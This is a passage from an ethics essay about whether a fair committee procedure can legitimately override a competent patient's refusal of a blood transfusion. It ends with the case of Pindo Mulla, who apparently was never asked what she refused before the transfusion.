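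Defenders of the procedural view can reply that fairness gives people a reason to accept a decision even though it doesn't prove the decision correct. Voters who think the wrong candidate won an election usually still accept the result. Like the case for majority votes, this reply is weaker when the decision concerns one person's body. Defenders can therefore let the committee choose how to check competence but not let it override a competent refusal. That limit would protect the patient, but the doctor who wants to save her life would dispute it, and the committee can't settle the dispute with a procedure that already assumes the limit.

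Even so, better procedures can prevent many bad decisions. For example, Pindo Mulla could have told the judge what she refused if anyone had asked her before the transfusion.
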